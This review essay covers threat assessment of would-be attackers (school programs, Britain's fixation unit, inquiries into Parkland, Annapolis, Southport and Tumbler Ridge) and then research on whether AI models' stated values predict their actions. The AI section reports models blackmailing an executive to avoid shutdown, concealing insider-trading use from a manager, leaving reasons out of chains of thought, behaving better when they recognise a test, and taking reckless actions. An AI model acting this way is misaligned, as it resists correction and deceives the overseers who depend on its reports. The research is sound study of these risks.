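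The evidence from elsewhere is thinner and less favorable. Daviess cites a 2025 survey of 121 California high schools in which greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspension rates. A study of 98 schools examined a German program that trained staff and was based partly on Cornell's model. According to the review *Protecting Educators*, members of the schools' crisis teams felt safer afterward, but other staff did not.

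Most of the research concerns the Virginia model. *Holding collaboration together* cites a systematic review in which 18 of 23 articles on school threat assessment dealt with some version of it. Cornell, who helped write many of the studies, discloses a financial interest in the training. No independent team has yet repeated the trial.

### Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre

The best-known program outside the United States for public figures is a joint unit of the British police and the National Health Service. It opened in 2006 to deal with people who pursue obsessive quests or grievances against politicians and the royal family. According to Farnham (2026), a psychiatrist who has worked there since it opened, a nurse and a detective review each referral together and check police records. If they find evidence of mental disorder, fixation and threat, the unit contacts the person's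 doctor or local mental health team. It doesn't treat or detain anyone itself. In 2021 it received about 1,500 referrals and took no further action on about a third of them.

An early evaluation covered 100 consecutive people whom the unit had rated as a moderate or high concern. Of these, 86 had a psychotic illness. Local services admitted 57 to hospital, and the unit later lowered its rating to "low" for 80. The lower ratings are encouraging, but they came from the staff whose work was under evaluation, and a hospital admission would naturally reduce their concern.

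*Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment* (2016) examined 100 consecutive cases, comparing each person's worrying behavior and contacts with the police before and after the unit intervened. This measure is more objective because it doesn't rely on the unit's own ratings. However, people tend to come to the unit's attention when they are behaving unusually badly, and many would have calmed down anyway. Without a similar group whom the unit left alone, a before-and-after study can't separate that improvement from the effect of the intervention.

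Neither measure is a count of attacks. Farnham describes the unit's purpose as managing threats and getting ill people into care and, like Calhoun and Weston, does not claim to predict violence. The evidence that the unit serves that purpose is stronger than the evidence that it has prevented assassinations.

### Why no trial has shown fewer killings

School killings are too rare for an ordinary trial to detect whether threat assessment reduces them. Cornell calculates that 22 of about 130,000 American schools had a fatal shooting in 2024, so an average school could expect one every 5,909 years. In a trial of 1,000 schools with 500 in the control group, researchers would wait about 12 years for one fatal shooting in the control group.

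Even if threat assessment prevented half of these shootings, a trial would need nearly 50 fatal shootings in the control group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If researchers could randomly assign every school in the country, half to each group, reaching that number would take more than four years. This estimate is optimistic because some fatal shootings at schools are not planned attacks by students.

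*Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, 2024) likewise says that a randomized trial with school homicide as the outcome does not seem feasible. It notes that no student had died in a school homicide in Virginia since 1998, and that Florida had not had a school homicide since 2018, but it doesn't credit threat assessment for this. Virginia's record is especially weak evidence for threat assessment because it began three years before the guidelines existed.

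Control groups are also getting harder to find. Florida required every school to use the Virginia guidelines after the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, so researchers there had no schools without them for comparison. By 2025, according to Cornell, most states required or encouraged threat assessment and 85% of schools reported having a team. In August 2025 the American National Standards Institute approved a school security standard that includes threat assessment. Cornell is now directing a national study with funding from the Justice Department.

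A school may have a threat assessment team that does very little, though. Cornell and Maeng found that 24% of Virginia schools conducted no assessments in 2017–18, and in 2018 only 53% of high school staff knew that their school used threat assessment. Florida switched to its own threat assessment model in January 2024, so the 2021–22 results may not apply to what its schools do now.

Successful interventions can also go uncounted, because a school records "no attempt" both when a team persuades a student to give up his plan and when a student never had one. In the Florida data, students tried to carry out about the same share of serious and very serious threats (35% and 34%), but schools stopped 63% of the attempts in very serious cases and only 46% in serious ones. Closer supervision in very serious cases may explain the difference, although a fistfight is also harder to prevent than a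 planned stabbing.

### Who gets referred and punished

Critics argue that threat assessment can harm the students it is supposed to help. The Education Law Center objects in *K-12 Threat Assessment Processes Civil Rights Impacts* (2022) that threat assessment leads to profiling of Black, Brown and disabled students and gives the police private information about them. Searchlight New Mexico describes a first-grader with autism whose mother took him out of the Albuquerque public schools after staff assessed him as a possible threat. She called him "a student who is struggling." Withdrawals by parents don't count as suspensions or expulsions, so a study of discipline would miss them. In Florida, parents withdrew 143 students after assessments.

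Referral data support part of the criticism. In Florida, teams assessed 1.5% of Black students, 0.9% of White students and 0.6% of Hispanic students. They assessed 2.1% of students with a special education plan, roughly three times the rate for others. In Virginia, teams assessed Black students at 1.3 times the rate of White students, and special education students at 3.9 times the rate of others.

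The data on discipline and arrests after an assessment are more reassuring. Cornell, Maeng and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral threat assessment and equity in exclusionary school discipline*, studied about 19,000 Florida students who had been assessed. The seriousness of the threat strongly predicted the punishment. Black and Hispanic students had slightly higher suspension rates than White students, but did not differ from them in expulsions or changes of school. Disabled students received less of this discipline than others, perhaps partly because federal law gives them extra protection. Maeng also found no racial gap in arrests and charges.

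Unequal referral still led to unequal suspension rates, even though assessed Black and White students received out-of-school suspensions at nearly the same rate (about 27% and 26%). Schools assessed a larger share of Black students, so about 41 in every 10,000 Black students were suspended after an assessment, compared with 24 in every 10,000 White students.

A comparison that Maeng makes in favor of threat assessment has the same problem. After an assessment, schools expelled Black students at 1.6 times the rate of White students, whereas the ratio for Florida school discipline in general was 2.4. But the first ratio covers only assessed students, while the second presumably covers all enrolled students. When calculated for all enrolled students, the ratio for expulsions after an assessment is about 2.6, so there is no sign that threat assessment narrowed the gap.

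Researchers don't know why referral rates differ. Staff may be quicker to see some students as dangerous, or some students may make more threats, perhaps because their schools aren't meeting their needs. In *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025), the odds of an attack after referral were 26% higher for Black students and 34% higher for students with a special education plan. If staff had referred these students on weaker grounds, we would expect lower odds. This is some evidence against biased referral, but staff at the same schools also decided whether a scuffle counted as an attack, so bias could have affected both records.

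Threat assessment doesn't seem to harm students' progress at school. Maeng, Winter and colleagues (2025), in *How prevalent are adverse academic outcomes following a school threat assessment?*, found that assessed students in 202 Florida high schools dropped out at about the same rate as other students. Daviess makes the result look better than it is by comparing the assessed students' 0.8% dropout rate with 3.2% for students in general. The 3.2% covers four years of high school, or about 0.8% a year.

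Many places don't have enough data for even these comparisons. Education Week's *Do Schools Use Threat Assessment Fairly?* (2023) quotes a report on Texas that found the state's data did not show what police did with students referred by schools. Florida now requires schools to report the race, sex and grade of every student a team assesses, but not disability, the category with the widest gap in referrals.

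## Inquiries into attacks that followed a warning

Outcome studies record how a team classified a case and what happened next, but rarely why the team made its decision. An inquiry into a single attack can sometimes establish the reasons, because investigators obtain the files and question the people who wrote them. In four recent cases, someone had assessed the attacker beforehand and done little or nothing. In Annapolis, Maryland, and Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the assessors had seen hostile or violent messages but no definite plan. In Parkland, Florida, and Southport, England, they closed the case despite knowing of both explicit statements and dangerous behavior.

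### Parkland

On February 14, 2018, Nikolas Cruz killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, which he had left a year earlier. The previous September, a video blogger had told the FBI that someone using the name "nikolas cruz" had commented on one of his videos, "I am going to be a professional school shooter." According to the House Oversight Committee's *HJC, OGR Release Key Takeaways FBI Briefing Parkland School Shooting*, agents in Mississippi interviewed the blogger and searched social media, then closed the case because they couldn't identify the writer. They could have asked YouTube for help but thought federal prosecutors were unlikely to agree to a request.

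A second tip gave the FBI details that the first had lacked. On January 5, 2018, a friend of the Cruz family spoke to the FBI's tip line for 13 minutes. According to the Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Commission's *Initial Report* (2019), she described Cruz's gun purchases, his mutilation of animals and his worsening temper. She gave his Instagram usernames and the address where he was living, and feared he would carry out a school shooting. The operator found the September tip and consulted a supervisor, according to WHYY's *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress*, but nobody forwarded the information to a field office or the local police. The tip line's staff recorded the call as having no lead value, and the commission never learned exactly why. The FBI conceded that the staff had not followed its protocols, according to The Gazette,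 an Iowa newspaper.

The tip line received some 765,000 calls in a year, and about one in ten became a lead, according to WGBH's *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress* (2018). Calls alone produced more than 200 leads a day, so operators need some way to discard most of what they hear. But it is hard to think of a sensible rule that would have discarded this call, which was about a named man with guns who had apparently already announced a school shooting online.

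People in Florida had other information about Cruz. He told one student that he wanted to shoot up the school, then said he was joking. He told a coworker's mother that he could do it. Neither woman reported this until after the attack. Education Week (2018) reported that the county sheriff's office had responded to 49 calls involving Cruz or his address. Mental health workers had evaluated him several times before deciding that he was not a threat to himself or others.

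Cruz's school had conducted a threat assessment of him in September 2016. The assistant principal in charge had never taken part in one in 31 years as a teacher and administrator, and a colleague had to start the paperwork for him. Two students told the commission's investigators that they later went to the school's administrators about Cruz, and one was confident he had called Cruz a threat to shoot up the school. He recalled the assistant principal telling him to look up autism on Google. The administrators denied having any such conversation, but the investigators found the students highly credible.

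The commission recommended that schools base threat assessment on "behavior, not an actual threat." This is reasonable advice for a district whose teams acted only after a threat, but Cruz's case is a weak argument for it because he had told several people that he would or could shoot up a school. If the FBI had followed up every explicit statement by someone it could identify, it would have reached him in January.

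Sheriff Bob Gualtieri, who chaired the commission, said that "in the aggregate" it was obvious Cruz's behavior was escalating, but nobody had all the information about it before the attack. The clearest evidence of planning was a video and some notes on Cruz's phone, which investigators searched under a warrant after his arrest.

### Capital Gazette

On June 28, 2018, a man killed five people at the Annapolis office of the *Capital Gazette*. Seven years earlier, the newspaper had reported his conviction for harassing a woman he knew from high school. He sued for defamation and lost because the article was accurate. In *Going Dark Redux*, Meloy and Kupper reconstructed the case from the criminal and civil court records.

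The man posted 871 messages on Twitter, nearly all of them between 2012 and January 2016. Meloy and Kupper picked out 154 as especially concerning. He repeatedly suggested that journalists and judges should kill themselves, and in 2014 he sent a police chief a message about mass shootings that included the newspaper's address. None of the messages met Maryland's threshold for prosecution. He later told a court-appointed psychiatrist that he had wanted to instill fear without making an outright threat.

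Meloy and Kupper describe the wording of some of the attacker's messages as veiled or vague, but they still classed them as direct threats because he had tagged the target or the police. A researcher who sorts threats by recipient could therefore count him among the few attackers who threatened their targets directly, even though a prosecutor would say he had made no criminal threat.

A local detective reviewed the messages in May 2013 and decided that the man was not a threat. He also wrote that "there is a safety concern and this may escalate," and urged monitoring, but nobody did anything else to manage the risk. The detective may have been right at the time, since the man had first fantasized about attacking the newspaper only two months earlier and did not buy the weapon until 2017. But an assessment describes someone at one time, and this one needed repeating, especially after the man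 lost his job in 2014 and lost his last appeal in January 2016.

After that appeal failed, he stopped posting. Over the next two and a half years he prepared the attack, while the people he had frightened assumed he had moved on. Meloy and Kupper call this *going dark* and argue that attackers' visible activity online tends to fall as their preparation offline increases. In an earlier study they found a similar pattern in three right-wing terrorists, particularly in the final week. They say threat assessors should be urgently concerned if someone who has posted intensely about a target for months or years suddenly stops. They recommend that a member of the assessment team then talk to him in person and keep in contact.

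That is sensible advice about a man who has already frightened people for years, because an assessor who relies on his posts will learn nothing more once they stop. But the evidence that silence is a warning sign comes from a handful of attackers. Someone who has just lost his last appeal has an obvious innocent reason to stop writing about his case, and nobody has counted the angry litigants who go quiet and never attack anyone. The pattern is also less clear in this case than Meloy and Kupper suggest. In the fall of 2015 the man was already watching a courthouse he considered attacking, yet he was still posting in November and December.

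The victims' families had hired Meloy as an expert witness in their suit against the newspaper's owners, whom they accused of failing to manage the threat. The suit settled before opening statements, so no court ruled on that accusation. Meloy also earns income from the TRAP-18, which he and Kupper used to score the case. They found seven of its 18 signs in the tweets alone and 14 in the complete files. Pathway behavior was among the signs missing from the tweets, so someone who read every public message would have found no evidence of preparation.

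### Southport

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old attacked eleven children and two adults with a knife in Southport, killing three girls. Schools had referred him three times to Prevent, a British program for people at risk of becoming terrorists. Police officers screen the referrals and can pass a case to Channel, a panel of several agencies that arranges support.

A teacher made the first referral about the Southport attacker on December 5, 2019, when he was 13. His previous school had excluded him for having a knife, he had admitted taking one there ten times, and he had looked up school shootings during a lesson. Six days later he went back to his old school with weapons. According to the Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), he meant to kill a particular pupil, couldn't get to him and attacked another at random.

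According to the Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025), a Prevent officer attended a meeting that month at which police described the assault as apparently planned and said the boy had talked of finishing off his victim with the knife. Prevent still closed the case in January 2020, on the grounds that it raised no terrorism or extremism concerns and that other agencies were supporting him. In 2021 it received two more referrals, one about his social media posts and one about an internet search for "London Bomb" and his interest in various conflicts. Officers assessed each using only the information in the referral and closed it in about two weeks.

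The officers were deciding whether the boy was a terrorism case, not whether he was likely to hurt someone. He arguably met even their test, which, under a June 2019 letter to Prevent staff, covered people obsessed with mass violence who had no particular target group. The review concluded that he should have gone to Channel. Lord Anderson, who examined the case separately, agreed that the first referral should have gone forward, according to Hansard (2025). The public inquiry found that Prevent should have passed on all three referrals.

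On March 17, 2022, the boy went missing from home, and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone and admitted he had thought about using poison. Stating a violent intention to police while carrying a weapon would be serious under any version of threat assessment. The two probationary constables who dealt with him knew very little about his past, and the police put the incident down to mental health problems. In *Statement from Chief Constable Sacha Hatchett, Lancashire Constabulary*, Hatchett accepted that her force could have arrested him that day and had not adequately assessed the risk.

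Sir Adrian Fulford, the inquiry's chair, concluded that officers with a reasonable grasp of the boy's history would have arrested him. They would then probably have searched his home and found the ingredients for a poison, along with terrorist material. But the agencies lost track of his history as the case moved between them. The police considered their job done once they had referred the boy to someone else, social workers repeatedly moved him to a lower level of support, and a forensic mental health service closed his case without a structured assessment of the danger he posed to others. Fulford said the most important conclusion of the inquiry's first phase was that the agencies had failed to take responsibility for the risk.

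He also found that agencies had used the boy's autism to excuse his violence. Fulford stressed that it would be wrong to associate autism in general with violence, but he thought this boy's autism increased the risk because it intensified his interest in atrocities and his sense of grievance. If the Parkland student's account is accurate, a school administrator there made a similar mistake. Even if a diagnosis helps explain why someone talks about killing, an assessor still has to find out whether he intends to do it.

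In the week before the attack, the boy's parents learned that he was collecting weapons and still meant to carry out an attack outside the home. They told no agency, because they feared the authorities would take him into care or custody. Fulford found that the attack would not have happened if they had reported what they knew. He recommended that the inquiry's second phase consider what single agency or structure should handle such cases. He also recommended considering a risk-assessment tool that public services could share, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure*.

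### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

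OpenAI's fullest account is a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning."

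O'Leary did not describe the conversations. OpenAI said it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities," according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees had discussed alerting the police, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of the same reporting, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police.

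The rule, as Edelson quotes it, required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." A violent scenario could be a plan, a fantasy or a piece of fiction. Until the conversations are public, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers misapplied the rule or the rule was too strict.

OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. O'Leary wrote that they now allow for a user who may pose an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioral experts help to assess difficult cases. The Secret Service had similarly advised communities in 2023 not to wait for a time and place. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

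She also wrote that the company had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago," presumably before the shooting. She did not mention a review of accounts OpenAI had already banned. If the company had adopted the looser criteria by January and applied them to old cases, it might have reported this one in time.

A ban enforces a company's rules but does little about any threat the person poses. Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. The company has promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated system flags an account.

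The people who say OpenAI would now refer the account know what the user went on to do, so hindsight bias may have affected their judgment. They also don't say how many other accounts the company would refer. If 500 million people use ChatGPT and the new criteria catch one in 100,000 of them, the police will receive 5,000 reports, nearly all about people who would never have attacked anyone. Some of them will have told a chatbot about violent thoughts because they wanted help.

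### What each assessor had in hand

| Decision | What the assessor was deciding | Statements known | Behavior known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annapolis: detective, May 2013 | Whether the man was a threat | Hostile tweets, none chargeable | Earlier harassment |
| Parkland: FBI, October 2017 | Whether agents could identify the writer | Explicit | None |
| Parkland: FBI, January 2018 | Whether the call had lead value | Explicit | Gun purchases, cruelty to animals |
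| Southport: Prevent, January 2020 | Whether it was a terrorism or extremism case | Explicit | Carrying knives, an armed attack at a school |
| Southport: police, March 2022 | How to deal with a missing boy | Explicit | Carrying a knife |
| Tumbler Ridge: OpenAI, June 2025 | Whether there was credible and imminent planning | Reportedly violent scenarios | None made public |

A rule requiring an imminent threat did the most damage at Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's reviewers were worried enough to ban the user but were not allowed to make a referral on that basis alone. The law on threats may have had a similar effect in Annapolis. Without an offense to charge, the police had no grounds to arrest the man and could only have managed the risk he posed, which is what threat assessment units do.

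A different definition of a threat would have changed little in Parkland and Southport. The FBI's operator and the Lancashire constables each knew of an explicit statement and a sign of preparation, and either should have been enough to keep the case open. But neither the operator nor the constables had a duty to find out more, or a colleague with that duty.

Giving more weight to behavior than to statements would not have been enough in Annapolis either, because the man started preparing only after the detective had looked into him, when nobody was investigating him any longer.

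### Similar files that ended in nothing

Nobody holds a public inquiry when the police close a file and the person never hurts anyone. According to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026), officers have screened more than 66,000 Prevent referrals since 2015, and Channel panels have considered about 12,850 cases. Roughly 53,000 referrals went no further than the police. Some must have concerned other boys who carried knives and read about massacres. If there were 500 such boys and one became a killer, his file would look damning to an inquiry, but an officer who had read all 500 before the attack might not have been able to pick it out. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* reports disagreement over whether the case was unique, but finds that it has enough in common with other cases in the system to make change urgent.

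An inquiry also has to guess what would have happened if someone had acted. WPXI reported that David Bowdich, then the FBI's acting deputy director, told senators that even if the bureau had done everything right, he was "not sure we could have stopped this act." Fulford was much more confident that the Southport attack could have been prevented, and with better reason. The police could have arrested the boy for carrying the knife, and a search would probably have found evidence of further serious crimes. If the FBI had sent the January tip to its Florida agents, they would still have had to find a way to stop Cruz.

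Inquiries are more reliable when they compare what people did with the rules in force at the time. The tip line's staff broke the FBI's protocols, and Prevent officers closed a case that seemed to fit guidance issued seven months earlier. Both would have been mistakes even if nobody had died. To show that a rule was too strict, an investigator would also need to know what became of the other people it let through. For OpenAI's old rule, those are the other users whom its reviewers considered reporting to the police but did not.

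## Experiments comparing what AI models say with what they do

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge a user by what she typed to a chatbot. Researchers have also studied whether what an AI model writes about its values and intentions predicts what it will do. They have a large advantage over people who study attackers because they can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, put it in the situation they asked about, and count what happens.

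The models in these experiments are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. All their output is writing, so the line between saying and doing is less clear than it is for people. Output counts as an action when other software carries it out, for instance by sending an e-mail or running a command. A model that works through a task this way is called an *agent*. Developers want to know whether an agent is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and the easiest way to find out would be to ask it.

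A model's *stated intention* can take several forms:

- **Answers about values.** A researcher asks whether the model agrees with a value, such as loyalty, or which of two outcomes it prefers.
- **Predictions of its own behavior.** A researcher asks, for example, how often the model would abandon a correct answer if a user objected.
- **Chain of thought.** This is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. It resembles an attacker's diary more than a threat, because the model produces it while working on a task, without anyone asking about its intentions.

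### Stated values and choices

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic such as health or religion. In a separate prompt, each model chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The choice contradicted the stated value in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 combinations of value and setting, depending on the model. For example, one model rejected "social power" as a value for the workplace in India, then chose to make the team's decisions and enforce its own deadlines.

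Shen and colleagues call the gap substantial. Their main score, which focuses on the values that models rejected, averaged between 0.18 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.3. The statements still carried information about the actions. The published figures for GPT-4o-mini imply that it had rejected the value in about 64% of the cases where it chose the action against that value and in about 12% of the others, which is a likelihood ratio of between 5 and 6.

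A bigger problem is that the models never carried out the actions. They only picked one of two written descriptions, which is much like answering a second questionnaire. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes this objection to another study of the same type. In its own experiment, 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose, and they picked the short version more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative.

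*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models. They filled in questionnaires about personality and self-control, then did tasks from psychology that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists expect in people, and chance alone would give 50%. Telling the models to play an agreeable character greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed how often they gave in to a user.

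Broad personality traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, so these results are less damning than they look. Several of the same researchers addressed this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a particular game. When the question and the task came in the same conversation, intentions and behavior had an average correlation of 0.40 on three of the four tasks, about as high as in people. On the fourth, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so stronger reported intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers.

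When the researchers asked the question in one conversation and ran the task in another, the correlation fell sharply for most models, and it fell most for sycophancy. In a shared conversation, the model's earlier answer is part of the text it is continuing, which may be the only reason its behavior matches that answer. A developer who interviews a model before releasing it can't rely on this effect, because users will start new conversations. The correlation held up better for honesty and implicit bias, where behavior was also more stable from one conversation to the next.

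Another possible reason the models' self-reports don't match their behavior is that psychologists wrote the questionnaires for humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced them with 300 items about the habits of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or hedging. The self-reports still didn't match behavior, except on how wordy the models were.

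How well a model's statements predict its actions also depends on the kind of behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models rank 72 potential donation recipients, then tested their behavior in separate conversations. The rankings closely predicted which recipients the models would advise a user to support, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they had ranked low.

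The rankings were much worse at predicting how hard the models worked. In one test, the researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a certain recipient. Two models did slightly better when they had ranked the recipient high, one did slightly worse, and two showed no difference. On longer agent tasks, the researchers found no effect. We would expect a model's charity recommendations to match its stated favorites because the two tasks are so similar, but the recommendation is still the conduct that matters to a user deciding where to send money.

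### Predictions of their own behavior

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can forecast how often they will misbehave. It covered nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, with three of the nine tested in two versions. The models took nine existing tests on behaviors such as lying under pressure, breaking a company's policies and blackmail. Each test contains many situations, and the researchers checked whether a model's forecasts were higher for the situations in which it misbehaved more often.

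| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about "capable AI agents in general," from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
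| The model's behavior in newly written, similar situations | 0.14 |
| How other models behaved in the same situations | 0.53 |

A model's forecast of its own behavior from a description had almost no predictive value. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the model did just as well when forecasting the behavior of AI agents in general. It seems to have relied on a general picture of AI assistants, probably learned from text about them, rather than special knowledge of itself. The largest models did no better than the small ones.

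When asked about themselves rather than AI agents in general, models consistently gave lower rates on the tests where a high rate is harmful, by about 15 percentage points. A model's assurance that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence, and biased in the model's favor.

The table is also evidence against always preferring to watch a model rather than ask it. When Blandfort and Pawar observed a model in new situations written to resemble those in a test, its behavior was a poor guide to what it did in the test itself, except in the blackmail test, where the correlation was 0.56. Even small changes in a situation may alter what a model does, so its behavior in one setting may not carry over to another that people would consider similar.

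*AgentHabit* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in everyday agent tasks. Fourteen models answered questions about 23 of their habits, such as what they do when they can't satisfy all of a user's requirements. Their answers only partly matched what they had done.

The best evidence that models can report on themselves comes from Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated ways, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They then tried to reverse this by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models about their intentions, such as whether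 they would rather avoid harm or accept it in pursuit of their goals. Across 15 models, stated intentions and measured harmfulness had a correlation of 0.90.

The averages are less reassuring than the correlation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness but stated no harmful intentions.

| Models | Harmfulness of responses | Harmful intentions stated |
|---|---|---|
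| After training on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| After training on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 |

After retraining on correct answers, the models again denied almost all harmful intentions, so a developer who relied on the interview would have thought the retraining had worked. But the retrained models' responses were still about six times as harmful as those of the original models.

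Vaugrante and colleagues compared models before and after training that changed them drastically, whereas Blandfort and Pawar looked at how one model's behavior varied between situations. Both results could be right, because a model's answers about itself may show that training has made it much more harmful overall without predicting where it will do harm. The 15 models were also all variants of three closely related models, so the correlation may not hold for models from other developers.

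### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought might be more revealing than an interview, because the model writes it while deciding what to do. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested this by planting hints. A model answered a multiple-choice question, then answered it again with a hint added, such as the answer hidden in the question's metadata. If it switched to the hinted answer, it had very likely used the hint. In such cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

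In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that nobody has established how often a model would leave out a hint by chance. (In one passage they reverse the result, writing that models fail to mention the hint 20% to 30% of the time.) They add that experts disagree about whether a chain of thought describes the process that produces an answer. These are good reasons not to treat the omissions as deceit. They matter less to a developer who wants to learn from the chain of thought why a model gave an answer, because it usually left out the reason, whether or not the model was being deceitful.

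Omissions also occur when nobody has planted anything. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written steps probably did not determine the answer. Results vary by task and model.

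A chain of thought can still be informative when it does contain a plan. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model managed a stock portfolio under pressure from its supposed employer and received an insider tip. In some runs it wrote in its chain of thought that it could not admit to using the tip, then gave its manager a different explanation. Someone who read only the report to the manager would have missed the deception that the chain of thought revealed.

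### Blackmail at a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment on harmful acts by agents, gave models access to e-mail at fictional companies. In one scenario, the messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and three other leading models did so in about 80%. Some models acknowledged in their chain of thought that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, so their stated ethical judgments did not predict their actions.

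The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Both rates are well below 96%, which suggests that the instruction changed the model's behavior.

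*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication in which 48 newer runs of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario produced no harmful acts. Some of the blackmail runs ended before the model had finished deciding. Even if all 48 had been clear refusals, the true rate of harmful acts could be as high as about 6%. The scenarios had also been public for about a year, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

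### When a model recognizes the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens the main advantage of observing behavior, which is that actions are supposed to be harder to fake than words. If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, researchers can't learn how it behaves elsewhere by repeating the test.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report it published about the new model in October 2025, left out the full results for three scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2025), the model had often written that it recognized each scenario as a test. Anthropic expected that the model also recognized them in many runs where it did not say so, and did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real situations of that kind.

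Experiments that directly alter a model's recognition that it is being tested give better evidence that this recognition changes behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's chain of thought, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. Other researchers adjusted models' internal activity to make them treat a situation as more or less like a test. This also changed the models' behavior, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed amount to every measured rate of harm.

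System cards from 2026 indicate that the problem has grown. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. In June, Anthropic described significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, some of it detectable only by examining the model's internal activity. The same card reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity marked them as transgressions as it took them. Neither the model's words nor its actions would have revealed this internal marking.

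Scores on behavioral tests have improved. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated audit, where it scored better than Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Despite the better audit scores, Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low," citing incidents found during cybersecurity testing.

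### Lessons from ape language research

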